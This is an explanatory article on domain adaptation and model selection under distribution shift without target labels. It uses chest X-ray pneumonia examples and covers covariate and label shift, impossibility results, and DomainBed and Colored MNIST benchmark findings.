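# Adapting and selecting machine-learning models under distribution shift without labelled target data

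## What shifts, and what a validation set is for

Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model learned from and the data people later use it on. A spam filter trained on one person's mail may have to sort very different mail for someone else, and a driving system trained on clear days has to work in fog. If the new data come with labels, meaning the correct answer for each example, engineers can count the model's errors and retrain it. Often there are no labels, because nobody has paid experts to write them or because the data have only just begun to arrive. Methods for this situation include domain adaptation, test-time adaptation and unsupervised model selection. They differ mainly in what they assume about the shift and what data they need.

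In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks to recognise pneumonia in chest X-rays from one hospital system and then tested them on X-rays from others. The National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH) supplied 112,120 images. Mount Sinai Hospital in New York supplied 42,396 without labels. The team read 405 radiologists' reports by hand, trained a text classifier on them, and used it to label the rest. Without those labels, they could not have counted the model's mistakes on the Mount Sinai images.

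The two collections differed in more than location. Pneumonia appeared in 1.2% of the NIH images and 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images. The Mount Sinai patients were older, averaging 63 years against 47, and most of their images came from portable scanners, which staff use for inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. The labelling rule was also looser for the Mount Sinai images than for the NIH images, because it counted an image as positive whenever the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

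The source domain, written p_s, is the distribution that the labelled training data came from. The target domain, written p_t, is the distribution on which people will use the model, and they have no labels for it. If a model is trained on data from NIH and used at Mount Sinai, NIH is the source and Mount Sinai is the target.

### Training, validation and test sets

Developers normally divide their labelled data into three sets. Zech and colleagues put 70% of the patients at each of these two hospitals into a training set, 10% into a validation set (which they call the "tune" set) and 20% into a test set, and kept all of a patient's images in the same set. Developers use the training set to fit the model's internal weights, the validation set to choose everything that training does not fit, and the test set for one final measurement.

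The choices in question are the hyperparameters and other design decisions, and there are a good many of them:

- the learning rate, which is the size of each correction to the weights. Zech and colleagues started at 0.01 and divided it by ten after every pass through the training data that failed to lower the error on the validation set;
- the stopping point, which in their case came after three such passes without improvement. More generally, developers save copies of a model as training goes on, called checkpoints, and keep the one that does best;
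- the architecture, for example the type of network and the number of layers;
- the training algorithm itself, where several compete;
- the decision threshold, the score above which the program reports pneumonia.

Each combination of these choices yields a candidate, and model selection is the rule for picking one. The usual rule, source validation, picks the candidate with the highest accuracy on held-out labelled source data. *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (2025) lists it as the simplest of several ways to choose a model when the target has no labels.

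Why should accuracy on held-out data be a guide to anything? The course note University of Edinburgh's *Training, Testing, and Evaluating Different Models* gives the standard argument. Write f for the model, x for an input, y for its label and L for the penalty when the prediction f(x) does not match y. What a developer wants to know is the expected penalty on future examples from some distribution p:

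R_p(f) = E[ L(y, f(x)) ], with (x, y) drawn from p.

We can't compute this directly because we don't know p. But the average penalty over M held-out examples is an unbiased estimate of it, meaning it is right on average across samples, provided the examples come from p. The note mentions in passing that this proviso is a big assumption and "usually wrong", because the world changes.

In the hospital case, the held-out examples come from p_s, so their average error is an estimate of R_{p_s}(f). The hospital that receives the model cares about R_{p_t}(f) instead. Collecting more validation images at NIH makes the estimate of R_{p_s}(f) more precise but does not change the gap between the two risks.

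This problem is easy to confuse with the inflated accuracy that comes from selecting a model on a validation set. When a developer tries many candidates on the same validation set, the winner's lead is often partly luck, and its accuracy on later data will be lower. A separate test set from the same hospital, untouched during selection, exposes that drop but doesn't show how the model will perform at another hospital. Zech and colleagues make this distinction. They followed standard practice against overfitting (fitting the accidents of the training sample), but their training, tuning and test sets all came from the same distribution, so good results on them were evidence only about further data from that distribution.

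*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) draws the stronger conclusion that choosing hyperparameters is itself a learning problem, at least as hard as fitting the weights, and that it also requires an assumption about how the test data relate to the training data. Source validation assumes that the two are similar. Developers seldom state this assumption because it holds by construction in the textbook setting.

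### Kinds of shift

A joint distribution over inputs and labels factors in two ways, p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x) = p(y) p(x|y). The common kinds of shift differ in which factor changes while another stays fixed.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes, but the probability of each label given the input stays the same: p_s(x) ≠ p_t(x) but p_s(y|x) = p_t(y|x). *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (Maharana, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car's vision system that was trained in clear weather and now operates in snow. In medical imaging, the usual causes are new scanners and imaging protocols and different patient populations, according to *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026). Most work on test-time adaptation addresses covariate shift.

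Under label shift, class frequencies change but the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same: p_s(y) ≠ p_t(y) and p_s(x|y) = p_t(x|y). This happens, for example, when a screening program trained on equal numbers of healthy and sick patients is used in a region where the disease is common. Medical authors often call it prevalence shift.

The relation between input and label can also change, so that the same input should now get a different label. The literature calls this concept shift and defines it, in the pure case, by p_s(x) = p_t(x) and p_s(y|x) ≠ p_t(y|x). *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a section of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives the example of soft drink names, which vary across the United States. In medicine, the change may come from the people who write the labels. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019) calls a change in labelling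 policy or in the annotators' experience annotation shift. Mount Sinai's looser rule for counting pneumonia is an example. The paper warns that correcting annotation shift may take laborious relabelling.

Some surveys add a fourth kind, conditional shift, in which each class stays as frequent as before but the examples within it change. For instance, the "car" class contains mostly sedans in training but mostly trucks in deployment.

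Label shift and covariate shift usually exclude one another. As an invented example using the real prevalence figures, suppose a certain shadow on the lung appears in 60% of pneumonia images and 5% of all others at both hospitals. Among 1,000 NIH images, about 12 show pneumonia. The shadow appears in 7 of those and in 49 of the other 988, so an image with the shadow has about a 13% chance of being a pneumonia case. Among 1,000 Mount Sinai images, the shadow appears in 205 pneumonia images and 33 others, so the chance is 86%. The disease and the scanner have not changed, and p(x|y) is identical, but p(y|x) is very different, so the label shift assumption holds and the covariate shift assumption fails. Dive into Deep Learning points out that both can hold together only when the input determines the label with certainty.

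By the same arithmetic, a model that had learned the NIH frequencies perfectly would give an image with the shadow a score of 0.13. With a decision threshold of 0.5, it would miss all 205 of the Mount Sinai pneumonia cases that show the shadow. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) warns that tuned decision rules may no longer work well when prevalence changes. It adds that accuracy itself depends on prevalence, so accuracy figures from two sites are not directly comparable, even if the model's accuracy on each class is the same at both.

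The natural assumption depends partly on whether the input causes the label or the label causes the input. Dive into Deep Learning recommends assuming label shift for diagnosis, because diseases cause symptoms, and covariate shift where the input causes the label. Real moves between hospitals seldom involve only one kind of shift, and the move from NIH to Mount Sinai mixes all three main kinds.

Identifying the type of shift matters because each remedy works only for particular types. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) explains that rescaling a model's outputs to a new prevalence is easy and often works, but only if nothing else has changed. If the cause is a new scanner, the same correction may badly distort the predicted probabilities. Methods that make images from different scanners look alike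 do not correct for a change in prevalence. The two causes can also alter a model's outputs in similar ways, which is one reason unlabelled data alone may not show which one is present.

### Four settings, by what is available

Researchers sort the methods by what data the developer has and when the model changes. The table covers only settings without target labels and follows the comparisons in *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (Xiao and Snoek, 2024) and *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (Liang, He and Tan, 2023).

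| Setting | Available from the source | Available from the target | When the model changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain generalisation | Labelled data, usually from several domains | Nothing | During training only |
| Unsupervised domain adaptation | Labelled data | Unlabelled inputs, before deployment | During training, on both sets together |
| Source-free adaptation | The trained model, without its data | The whole unlabelled set, for as many passes as needed | After training and before the final predictions |
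| Test-time adaptation | The trained model, normally without its data | A stream of unlabelled inputs | During use |

For the X-ray model, domain generalisation would mean that the developer trains on several hospitals, hopes that whatever they share will hold at the next one, and ships a fixed model. In unsupervised domain adaptation, Mount Sinai sends its unlabelled images to the developer, who trains on them along with the labelled NIH images. If NIH is not allowed to release patient data, Mount Sinai can take the finished model and adjust it on its own archive, which is source-free adaptation. If there is no archive, only the patients who come in each day, the model has to adapt with each new batch of images.

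*Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020), an early and influential work on test-time adaptation, gives privacy, bandwidth and profit as reasons why a model might be distributed without its training data. Not having this data also limits model selection. A hospital that has only the trained model cannot run even source validation on the versions it produces, because it lacks the labelled source images, so it has to rely on the settings the supplier recommends.

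Papers use the labels in the first column differently. Liang and colleagues use "test-time adaptation" as the umbrella term and place source-free adaptation under it. They separate the cases by how a method treats a series of unlabelled batches. A method may go over all the batches many times before it predicts anything, take each batch once and carry forward what it has learned, or adapt to each batch afresh and then discard the change. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) stresses that access to source data and the timing of updates are separate choices. Some methods for streams do keep a small sample of source data. The data in a stream may also change without warning, for example from rain to snow to night. Maharana and colleagues treat this variant as a separate field, continual test-time adaptation.

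### Changing a model, ranking candidates, estimating accuracy

Three tasks run together in much of this literature, and success at one does not imply success at another.

Changing the model means producing new weights or new outputs from unlabelled target data, for instance by training the model on its own confident predictions. Ranking means ordering candidate models by their accuracy on the target, so as to use the best. *Ranking Models in Unlabeled New Environments* (Sun, Hou and colleagues, 2021) treats ranking as a separate problem from adaptation. It takes a collection of finished models, leaves their weights unchanged, and tries only to predict the order that target labels would have given. Estimating means predicting a single model's accuracy on the target, say 81% at Mount Sinai, so that somebody can decide whether to use it at all.

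Raschka (2018), in *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning*, gives an example of how a method can rank models correctly while misestimating their accuracy. Three models have accuracies of 75%, 70% and 65%. A method that rates every model ten points too low reports 65%, 60% and 55%, so it still selects the best model but underestimates its accuracy by ten points. Close estimates can also produce the wrong ranking. If two models have accuracies of 75% and 74%, underestimating the first by one point and overestimating the second by one point puts the worse model first.

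Adaptation needs both of the other tasks. Each combination of learning rate and number of updates produces a different adapted model, so someone has to choose among the candidates. These should always include the unadapted model, which is the source-trained model used as it is.

In research, experimenters can choose a candidate using target labels, because benchmark datasets include them and the experimenters only withhold them from the method. This is called oracle selection, and it can enter an experiment almost unnoticed. For example, Zech and colleagues set the decision threshold separately on each test set so that the model would catch 95% of the pneumonia cases there. That is a reasonable way to simulate a screening program, but a hospital without labels could not have found its threshold this way.

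Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not accept oracle selection as a valid way to benchmark methods, since it requires access to the domain that is supposed to be unseen. They allow it as a reference if researchers declare it, never compare an oracle-tuned method with a baseline tuned without one, and limit the access, because with unlimited access one could train on the target labels. In their own experiments, each algorithm gets 20 queries, one per hyperparameter setting, and only the final checkpoint is considered. Under such a limit, the oracle result may overstate a method's performance, because the choice used target labels, or understate it, because better settings went untried. With a fixed pool of candidates and enough labels, the oracle's pick is close to the best that any selection rule could have made, so the performance gap between it and a label-free rule's pick shows how much is lost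 by selecting without labels.

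## Why unlabelled target data cannot settle which model is best

Suppose a hospital has no target labels, but it knows the source distribution p_s(x, y) exactly and has seen enough unlabelled target inputs to know p_t(x) exactly too. A model's accuracy on the target also depends on p_t(y|x), the probability of each label given the input, which the hospital has no direct evidence about. To estimate that accuracy, it has to assume something about how the target relates to the source.

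Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, call a model's target accuracy identifiable if unlimited labelled source data and unlabelled target data would determine its value. They prove that if the model may be any classifier, its target accuracy is identifiable only when p_s(x, y), p_t(x) and the assumed kind of shift together leave just one possible p_t(y|x).

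One direction of the proof is immediate, because anyone who knows p_t(x) and p_t(y|x) can calculate any classifier's accuracy. For the other direction, suppose two versions of p_t(y|x) fit everything the hospital knows but differ on some inputs that occur in the target. Take a classifier that predicts 0 where the first version gives label 1 a higher probability than the second does, and 1 where the first version gives label 1 a lower probability. On all of those inputs, the classifier is wrong more often under the first version than under the second. Its accuracy therefore differs between the two versions, and the hospital cannot tell from its data which accuracy is correct.

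The condition "any classifier at all" matters because the accuracy of some classifiers can be known without knowing p_t(y|x) for each input. For example, a model that always predicts 1 is right exactly as often as label 1 occurs, so the hospital could work out its accuracy from the class frequencies alone.

No method of estimating accuracy therefore works for every kind of shift. If two kinds of shift can produce the same data but different accuracies, a method will give the same estimate for both and be wrong for at least one. Garg and colleagues illustrate this with two classes whose inputs follow overlapping bell curves, where the same observations imply one error under covariate shift and another under label shift. Their claim that the two errors differ for every classifier is too strong, because a sign mistake in the derivation hides cases where the differences cancel. For example, when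 the source classes are balanced, a classifier that cuts halfway between the two curves has the same error under both shifts. The corollary that no method works for every shift still holds, because it needs only one classifier for which the errors differ.

### A worked example

The same thing happens in a smaller example with invented figures. Let x be 1 if an X-ray shows a certain shadow and 0 if not, and let y be 1 if the patient has pneumonia. In the source data, half the patients have pneumonia. The shadow appears in 90% of the patients with pneumonia and 30% of those without. The target images are unlabelled, and 84% of them show the shadow.

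The hospital has two candidate models. Model f predicts pneumonia exactly when the shadow is present (y = x), and model g predicts pneumonia for everyone. On source data, f scores 80% and g scores 50%.

Under covariate shift, the chance of pneumonia given the image is the same in the target as in the source. Among 1,000 source patients, 600 have the shadow and 450 of those have pneumonia, which is 75%. Of the 400 without the shadow, 50 have pneumonia, or 12.5%. Applying these rates to 1,000 target patients gives 630 cases among the 840 with the shadow and 20 among the 160 without it.

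Under label shift, the rates of 90% and 30% carry over instead, and the hospital can solve for the share q of target patients who have pneumonia:

0.9q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.84, so q = 0.9.

Of the 900 patients with pneumonia, 810 have the shadow, and of the 100 without pneumonia, 30 have it.

| Per 1,000 target patients | If covariate shift holds | If label shift holds |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow, pneumonia | 630 | 810 |
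| Shadow, no pneumonia | 210 | 30 |
| No shadow, pneumonia | 20 | 90 |
| No shadow, no pneumonia | 140 | 70 |
| Accuracy of f | 77% | 88% |
| Accuracy of g | 65% | 90% |

Both columns contain 840 images with the shadow and 160 without, so the observable data are identical. But f is better by 12 points under covariate shift, while g is better by 2 points under label shift, and source validation selects f in both cases.

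The two models agree on every image that shows the shadow, so their ranking depends only on the 160 images that do not. On those, f is right about the healthy patients and g about the sick ones, so g is more accurate if more than half are sick. The sick share is 12.5% under covariate shift and 56% under label shift. Choosing the wrong model can reduce the hospital's accuracy by at most 16 percentage points, because two models' accuracies cannot differ by more than the share of inputs on which they disagree. The hospital can measure that share without labels. But with no assumption about the shift, either model's accuracy could be anywhere from 0 to 100%.

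The example also shows why Garg and colleagues say that estimating accuracy is as hard as finding the best predictor. If the hospital had a method for computing the true accuracy of any classifier, it could use the difference in accuracy between f and g to work out how many patients without the shadow are sick. If f were 12 points more accurate than g, 20 of those 160 patients would be sick. With enough such comparisons, the hospital could recover p_t(y|x) for every kind of input.

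### A bound with a term that needs target labels

A less ambitious aim is to put an upper limit on the target error. The best-known limit comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. For every model h in a chosen class of models, and leaving sampling error aside,

R_{p_t}(h) ≤ R_{p_s}(h) + D + λ.

R_{p_s}(h) is the error on the source, which source validation measures. D is a divergence between the source and target inputs. Any two models in the class disagree on some fraction of source inputs and some fraction of target inputs, and D is the largest difference between these two fractions over all pairs of models. The paper writes D as half of the HΔH-divergence. D requires no labels, and developers can approximate it by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. The easier the two are to tell apart, the larger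 the divergence.

The last term, λ, is the source error plus the target error of the best joint model, h*. This is the model in the class for which that sum is lowest.

The bound follows from three inequalities. The target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree on the target. That rate is at most their disagreement rate on the source plus D, by the definition of D. Their disagreement rate on the source is at most the sum of their source errors.

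Calculating λ requires the target error of h*, and finding h* requires the target errors of the other models, so λ cannot be calculated without target labels. Ben-David and colleagues assume that λ is small, meaning that one model works well on both the source and target data. Most later theories keep a similar term. *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation* (2017) derives a bound for weighted votes over many models and notes that its counterpart to λ cannot be controlled or estimated without target labels. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) marks 16 of the 24 entries in its list of bounds as containing a term that cannot be estimated.

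In the X-ray example, suppose the class contains only f and g. They disagree on 40% of source inputs and 16% of target inputs, so D is 24 points. The measurable part of the bound for f is 20 + 24 = 44%. The best joint model is f under both covariate shift and label shift, and λ is 43 and 32 points respectively. The bound on f's error is therefore 87% under covariate shift, where the true error is 23%, and 76% under label shift, where the true error is 12%. The bound for g exceeds 100% in both cases, so it gives no information.

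The bound also helps little in choosing between models. D and λ are the same for every model in the class, so ranking candidates by the bound means ranking them by source error. In the example, the bound ranks f first even when label shift makes g better.

One popular family of methods trains a network to produce similar internal features on source and target data, which makes D small. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet Des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives a counterexample in which the features match and the source error is low, yet adaptation can still fail. This is consistent with the bound, because changing the features changes how well any model built on them can perform, so λ may rise while D falls. A developer without target labels would see only that D had fallen.

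### The impossibility theorems

When D and λ are both small, the bound guarantees a low target error for a model that does well on the source. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that covariate shift, a popular assumption, cannot replace either condition. Even if covariate shift holds and one of D and λ is small, there are source and target inputs on which every learning algorithm can fail. For any algorithm and any sample size, some labelling of the target meets these assumptions but gives the algorithm at least a 50% chance of producing a predictor that is wrong on half or more of the target.

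In the construction for a small D, points lie at equal, tiny intervals along a line. The source contains every odd-numbered point, all labelled 0, and the target contains every even-numbered point. The models are thresholds, which give one label to points left of a cut and the other label to points right of it. Two thresholds disagree on the stretch between their cuts, and any stretch contains nearly equal shares of the source and target points, so D is close to zero. Covariate shift holds trivially, since no point occurs in both domains. The target labels could be all 0 or all 1, and the algorithm receives the same data either way. Whatever it outputs, its error rates in the two cases add up to 100%, so at least one of them is 50% or more.

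For a small λ, the target lies in a corner that makes up only a small part of the source. A model can label that corner either way and still do well on the source, so some model does well on both source and target whichever labelling is true. This construction is based on two simpler tasks that the algorithm cannot distinguish. Reweighting the source data to resemble the target cuts the target error from 100% to almost zero in one task, but raises it from zero to almost 100% in the other.

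These theorems show that no algorithm can guarantee success across a whole family of problems from those pairs of assumptions alone. They do not show that adaptation usually fails, and the paper says that it clearly works in practice. They also do not cover developers who have some target labels or can defend a stronger assumption. Ben-David and colleagues remark that little would change if the artificial-looking separation between odd and even points were softened by giving every missing point a very small weight. Source labels would then eventually reveal the answer, but only in samples much larger than the algorithm has. Garg and colleagues' result, by contrast, applies even with unlimited data.

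The same problem arises when a model returns a set of labels instead of one, with a guarantee that the set includes the right label, say, 90% of the time. *Conformal Calibration Transfer* (2026) proves that, without target labels or assumptions about the shift, such sets are essentially useless in the worst case. The proof uses a target distribution in which every label is equally likely whatever the input. To include the right label 90% of the time on that target, the sets must contain 90% of all labels on average.

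### Assumptions that make estimation possible

A developer who can justify assuming a particular kind of shift can often calculate the target error. Under covariate shift, weighting the source examples by p_t(x)/p_s(x) gives this error, provided that every kind of target input also occurs in the source. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) extends this method to source data with labels for only some cases, as when a hospital has diagnoses only for the patients doctors chose to test. The extension needs further assumptions about how the labelled cases were chosen.

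Under label shift with two classes, a model's error is

π(1 − TPR) + (1 − π)FPR,

where π is the share of positives in the target, TPR is the share of positives that the model catches, and FPR is the share of negatives that it wrongly flags. Labelled source data supply TPR and FPR, which stay the same under this assumption. For model f, with π = 0.9, the formula gives 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 12%, as in the table. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) proves a version for populations made up of several groups, where the class frequencies may change by a different amount in each group. The developer estimates π for each group from unlabelled target data and adds up the group errors in proportion to group size.

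Unlabelled data can sometimes rule an assumption out. In the X-ray example, label shift implies that between 30% and 90% of target images show the shadow, so a figure of 95% would have refuted it. Pure covariate shift is harder to refute, because it puts no restriction on p_t(x) except that the source must cover it. The figure of 84% is consistent with both assumptions, so the hospital would need outside knowledge to decide between them. It might know, for instance, that the target clinic sees only patients whom other doctors already suspect of having pneumonia.

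### Whether real shifts are as bad as the worst case

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, argue that worst-case analysis is too pessimistic because the true labels aren't chosen to defeat a particular model. If they were, models would score 0% on shifted data, which doesn't happen. Rosenfeld and Garg instead train a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the model on source data and disagree with it as much as possible on target data. They assume that the true labels are no worse for the model than the critic's labels. Under that assumption, the target error is at most the source error plus the increase in the critic's disagreement with the model from source to target data, plus a margin for sampling error.

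In tests on 11 image benchmarks, the limit held in 98.9% of cases when the critic received only the model's output scores, and it differed from the true error by 15 points on average. It held in only 75% of cases when the models came from training that makes source and target features look alike. The researchers had predicted this weakness, since such training suppresses the disagreement that the critic searches for.

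This is good evidence that common benchmark shifts are milder than the worst cases the theorems allow. Average thresholded confidence, which Garg and colleagues propose after their own impossibility result, also comes within a few points of the true accuracy on many benchmarks. Both methods still need an assumption. Rosenfeld and Garg acknowledge that it is impossible to bound the error without one, and that relying on a method because it worked in past experiments assumes the same conditions will hold next time.

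Another reply is to average over possible situations. *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Dong, Liu and Mao, 2025) assigns a probability to each combination of source inputs, target inputs and true labelling rule, and judges a learner by its average target error. The best learner gives each target input the label that is most probable given the data. The remaining uncertainty about the target labels sets a minimum error for every learner. The paper considers only covariate shift, but similar reasoning helps in choosing between f and g. If w is the probability that label shift is the right description, and covariate shift is the only alternative, the expected lead of f over g is 12(1 − w) − 2w points, so g is the better choice only if w is above 6/7, or about 86%. A hospital with a rough idea of w can use this rule, but w has to come from experience with similar hospitals,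 because the unlabelled images fit both descriptions equally well.

### What more unlabelled data can do

More unlabelled images make the estimate of p_t(x) more precise. With 100 target images, the standard error of the 84% figure is about 3.7 points, and the label-shift estimate of g's accuracy is uncertain by about 6 points. With 10,000 images, the uncertainty in the label-shift estimate falls to 0.6 points, but g's estimated accuracy is still 65% under covariate shift and 90% under label shift. A million more images would leave the two estimates 25 points apart.

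*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for prediction sets that must be reliable for every class. It constructs two targets with identical inputs but different labels, and shows that any label-free rule reliable on both must return needlessly large sets on one of them. Even unlimited unlabelled inputs do not help, because the targets differ only in their labels. The paper then works out how many target labels would be enough.

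Unlabelled data are more useful when an assumption links the source and target domains. Ben-David and Urner's *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* studies problems where the assumptions are strong enough for learning to succeed, but the total amount of data needed grows with the number of possible inputs. In some of these problems, most of the data can be unlabelled target examples, and the labelled source sample doesn't need to be larger than in ordinary learning without a shift.

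## Choosing models with labelled data from the source domains

Source validation can pick a poor model when the source and target differ. How often this happens and how much it lowers accuracy are empirical questions. Most of the evidence comes from research on domain generalisation, which uses labelled data from several source domains.

### Two ways to validate on source data

Suppose a developer has labelled X-rays from hospitals A, B and C, wants to ship a model to hospital D, and has 20 combinations of settings to choose from. Pooled source validation works like this:

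1. Split each hospital's images into a training part and a validation part.
2. For each combination of settings, train one model on the three training parts together.
3. Measure each model's accuracy on the three validation parts together, and keep the best model.

Leave-one-domain-out validation tests every combination on a hospital that the model has not seen:

1. For each combination, train one model on A and B and test it on C, train a second on A and C and test it on B, and train a third on B and C and test it on A.
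2. Average the three accuracies.
3. Take the combination with the highest average and use it to train a final model on all three hospitals.

According to Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, pooled validation assumes that target examples resemble source examples, while leave-one-domain-out validation assumes that all the domains, including the target, come from the same distribution of domains. Under the second assumption, the shift from A and B to C is representative of the shift to D.

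The second assumption seems closer to real deployment, but the method has drawbacks. Three hospitals allow only three tests of how well a model transfers to a new hospital, however many images each one supplies. The trial models learn from two hospitals while the final model learns from three, so the best settings for the trial models may not be the best for the final model. The developer also has to train three models for each combination of settings instead of one.

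A variant that needs less computation sets one hospital aside for validation. Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, used both this variant and pooled validation on intensive-care records from four regions and chest X-rays from four sites. In some experiments they added a misleading feature to the data and gave the validation site a version of it between those at the training sites and the test site. This imitates a developer who has some labelled data from a site that resembles the target more than the training sites do. The drawbacks of setting a hospital aside are that the model never learns from its data and that the choice of model depends on a single change of hospital.

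### DomainBed

The present debate about these rules goes back to DomainBed, a testbed that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz introduced in 2020. They used it to compare nine training algorithms on seven image datasets. One was plain training, or empirical risk minimisation, which minimises the average error over all source examples. The other eight were more elaborate, with methods such as making a network's internal features look alike across domains. The researchers held out each domain in turn as the target, tried 20 random combinations of settings per algorithm, and applied each selection rule. They repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

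Under any one selection rule, no algorithm beat plain training by more than one percentage point on average. The table gives average target accuracy in per cent. The last column gives the average for plain training without Colored MNIST, an unusual dataset.

| Selection rule | Plain training | Best other algorithm | Plain training, without Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled source validation | 67.0 | 67.2 | 69.5 |
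| Leave-one-domain-out | 63.8 | 64.7 | 68.7 |
| Oracle (target labels) | 68.9 | 69.4 | 70.7 |

Changing the selection rule moved the average for plain training by up to five points, far more than any algorithm gained over plain training. A researcher who tunes a new algorithm with one rule and the baseline with another could therefore report an improvement that comes entirely from the tuning. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz recommended that anyone who proposes an algorithm also specify how to choose its settings.

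The last column shows that Colored MNIST accounts for much of the difference. Without it, leave-one-domain-out validation scores only 0.8 points below pooled validation, and the oracle scores 1.2 points above it. Most of the oracle's advantage comes from Terra Incognita, a set of wildlife photographs from cameras at four locations, where the oracle gained 5.5 points.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, also found that the oracle beat source validation only slightly on two larger datasets, DomainNet and NICO++, by 0.07 to 1.26 points across four groups of target domains. They warn, however, that information about the target can enter such benchmarks in other ways. Researchers may use what they already know about the target to narrow the range of settings, and most networks start from weights trained on ImageNet, a large collection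 of labelled photographs. On the OfficeHome dataset, a network that kept its ImageNet features and retrained only its last layer averaged 67.9% on the targets, against 65.5% for a network retrained throughout. Results on such datasets partly measure how well ImageNet features suit the target.

### Colored MNIST: a misleading clue

Colored MNIST is an artificial dataset in which a model must sort handwritten digits, each printed in one of two colours, into two classes. A digit's shape predicts the label correctly 75% of the time in every domain. Its colour predicts the label correctly 90% of the time in one domain, 80% in a second and 10% in the third.

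Its designers used it to test invariant risk minimisation, an algorithm that looks for features on which the same final classifier is best in every source domain. Shape passes this test. Colour does not, because its reliability varies. In DomainBed the algorithm had the following accuracies, in per cent:

| Target domain | Pooled validation | Leave-one-domain-out | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour right 90% of the time | 72.0 | 49.3 | 72.7 |
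| Colour right 80% of the time | 73.2 | 49.5 | 72.8 |
| Colour right 10% of the time | 10.1 | 10.0 | 65.2 |
| Average | 51.8 | 36.3 | 70.2 |

Most of this follows from how often colour and shape predict the label in the source domains. When the target is the 10% domain, colour predicts the label correctly in 85% of the source images and shape in 75%. Pooled validation therefore selects a model that relies on colour, which is right only 10% of the time on the target. When the target is one of the other two domains, the link between colour and label reverses between the two sources. No colour rule is right more than 55% of the time across both, so validation selects a model that relies on shape, and that model does well on the target.

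Leave-one-domain-out validation fails in the same way on the 10% domain and in a different way on the other two. When the 90% domain is the target, the sources are the 80% and 10% domains. A model trained only on the 80% domain learns to use colour, because colour is a better guide there than shape, and then scores about 10% on the other source. A model trained only on the 10% domain learns the reverse colour rule and scores about 20% on the other source. The average is 15%, whereas a network that has learned almost nothing scores about 50%, so the rule tends to select settings under which training barely works. Invariant risk minimisation cannot prevent this, because it works by comparing domains and each trial model is trained on only one. The final accuracies of 49.3% and 49.5% fit this explanation.

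Oracle selection finds a much better model for the 10% domain among the same 20 combinations of settings. With it, invariant risk minimisation reaches 65.2% there and plain training only 30.0%, so the algorithm does have an advantage. That advantage disappears with pooled validation, where plain training scores 10.0% and invariant risk minimisation 10.1%, because a model that ignores colour scores worse on the source data.

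A rule that rewards consistency across the sources would not necessarily help. With the 10% domain as the target, a colour model scores 90% and 80% on the two sources, while an ideal shape model scores 75% on both. The colour model has the higher average and the higher minimum. It also wins, by 80 to 75, when the rule subtracts the standard deviation from the average. The shape model wins only if the developer subtracts more than twice the standard deviation, and the source data give no reason to choose such a large penalty.

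Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, place Colored MNIST in a wider scheme. They set aside the features that determine the label and divide the rest into two groups. Diversity shift comes from features that occur in only one of the two domains, such as a new drawing style. Correlation shift comes from features that occur in both but have a different relation to the label. For a feature z that occurs in both domains, they measure it by

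D_cor = ½ Σ_z √(p_s(z) p_t(z)) Σ_y |p_s(y|z) − p_t(y|z)|,

with an integral in place of the first sum when z is continuous. If both colours are equally common, the colour feature in the example has a correlation shift of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, and no diversity shift.

Most of the algorithms Ye and colleagues tested beat plain training on no more than one of the two kinds of shift, diversity and correlation. PACS (photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches), OfficeHome and Terra Incognita have mainly diversity shift, so the small oracle gaps on most of those datasets are weak evidence about correlation shift. For Colored MNIST, Ye and colleagues used target labels to choose models. Measuring correlation shift also requires labels from both the source and target domains, so a developer without target labels cannot check whether it is present.

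### A selection rule tested on new datasets

A better-designed rule might work on ordinary data even if simple rules fail on an artificial example. Zaveri (2026) tested this in stages in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*. After a preliminary study on other datasets, Zaveri used the same 64 combinations of settings for every task and measured balanced accuracy, which is the model's accuracy on each class, averaged over all classes.

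To develop a rule, Zaveri used two datasets, VLCS and OfficeHome, and looked at the target accuracy of all 64 candidates on each of their eight targets. These results informed the design of a two-step rule. The first step keeps the 16 candidates with the highest pooled validation accuracy. The second step picks the one with the highest value of

R = (average leave-one-domain-out accuracy) − (standard deviation of that accuracy across the held-out sources).

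Zaveri then froze the rule and applied it to two datasets not used in its design: Terra Incognita, with four camera locations, and SVIRO, with synthetic images of the interiors of ten car models. For each of the 14 targets, the study compared the configuration chosen by the rule with the one chosen by pooled validation, training each five times.

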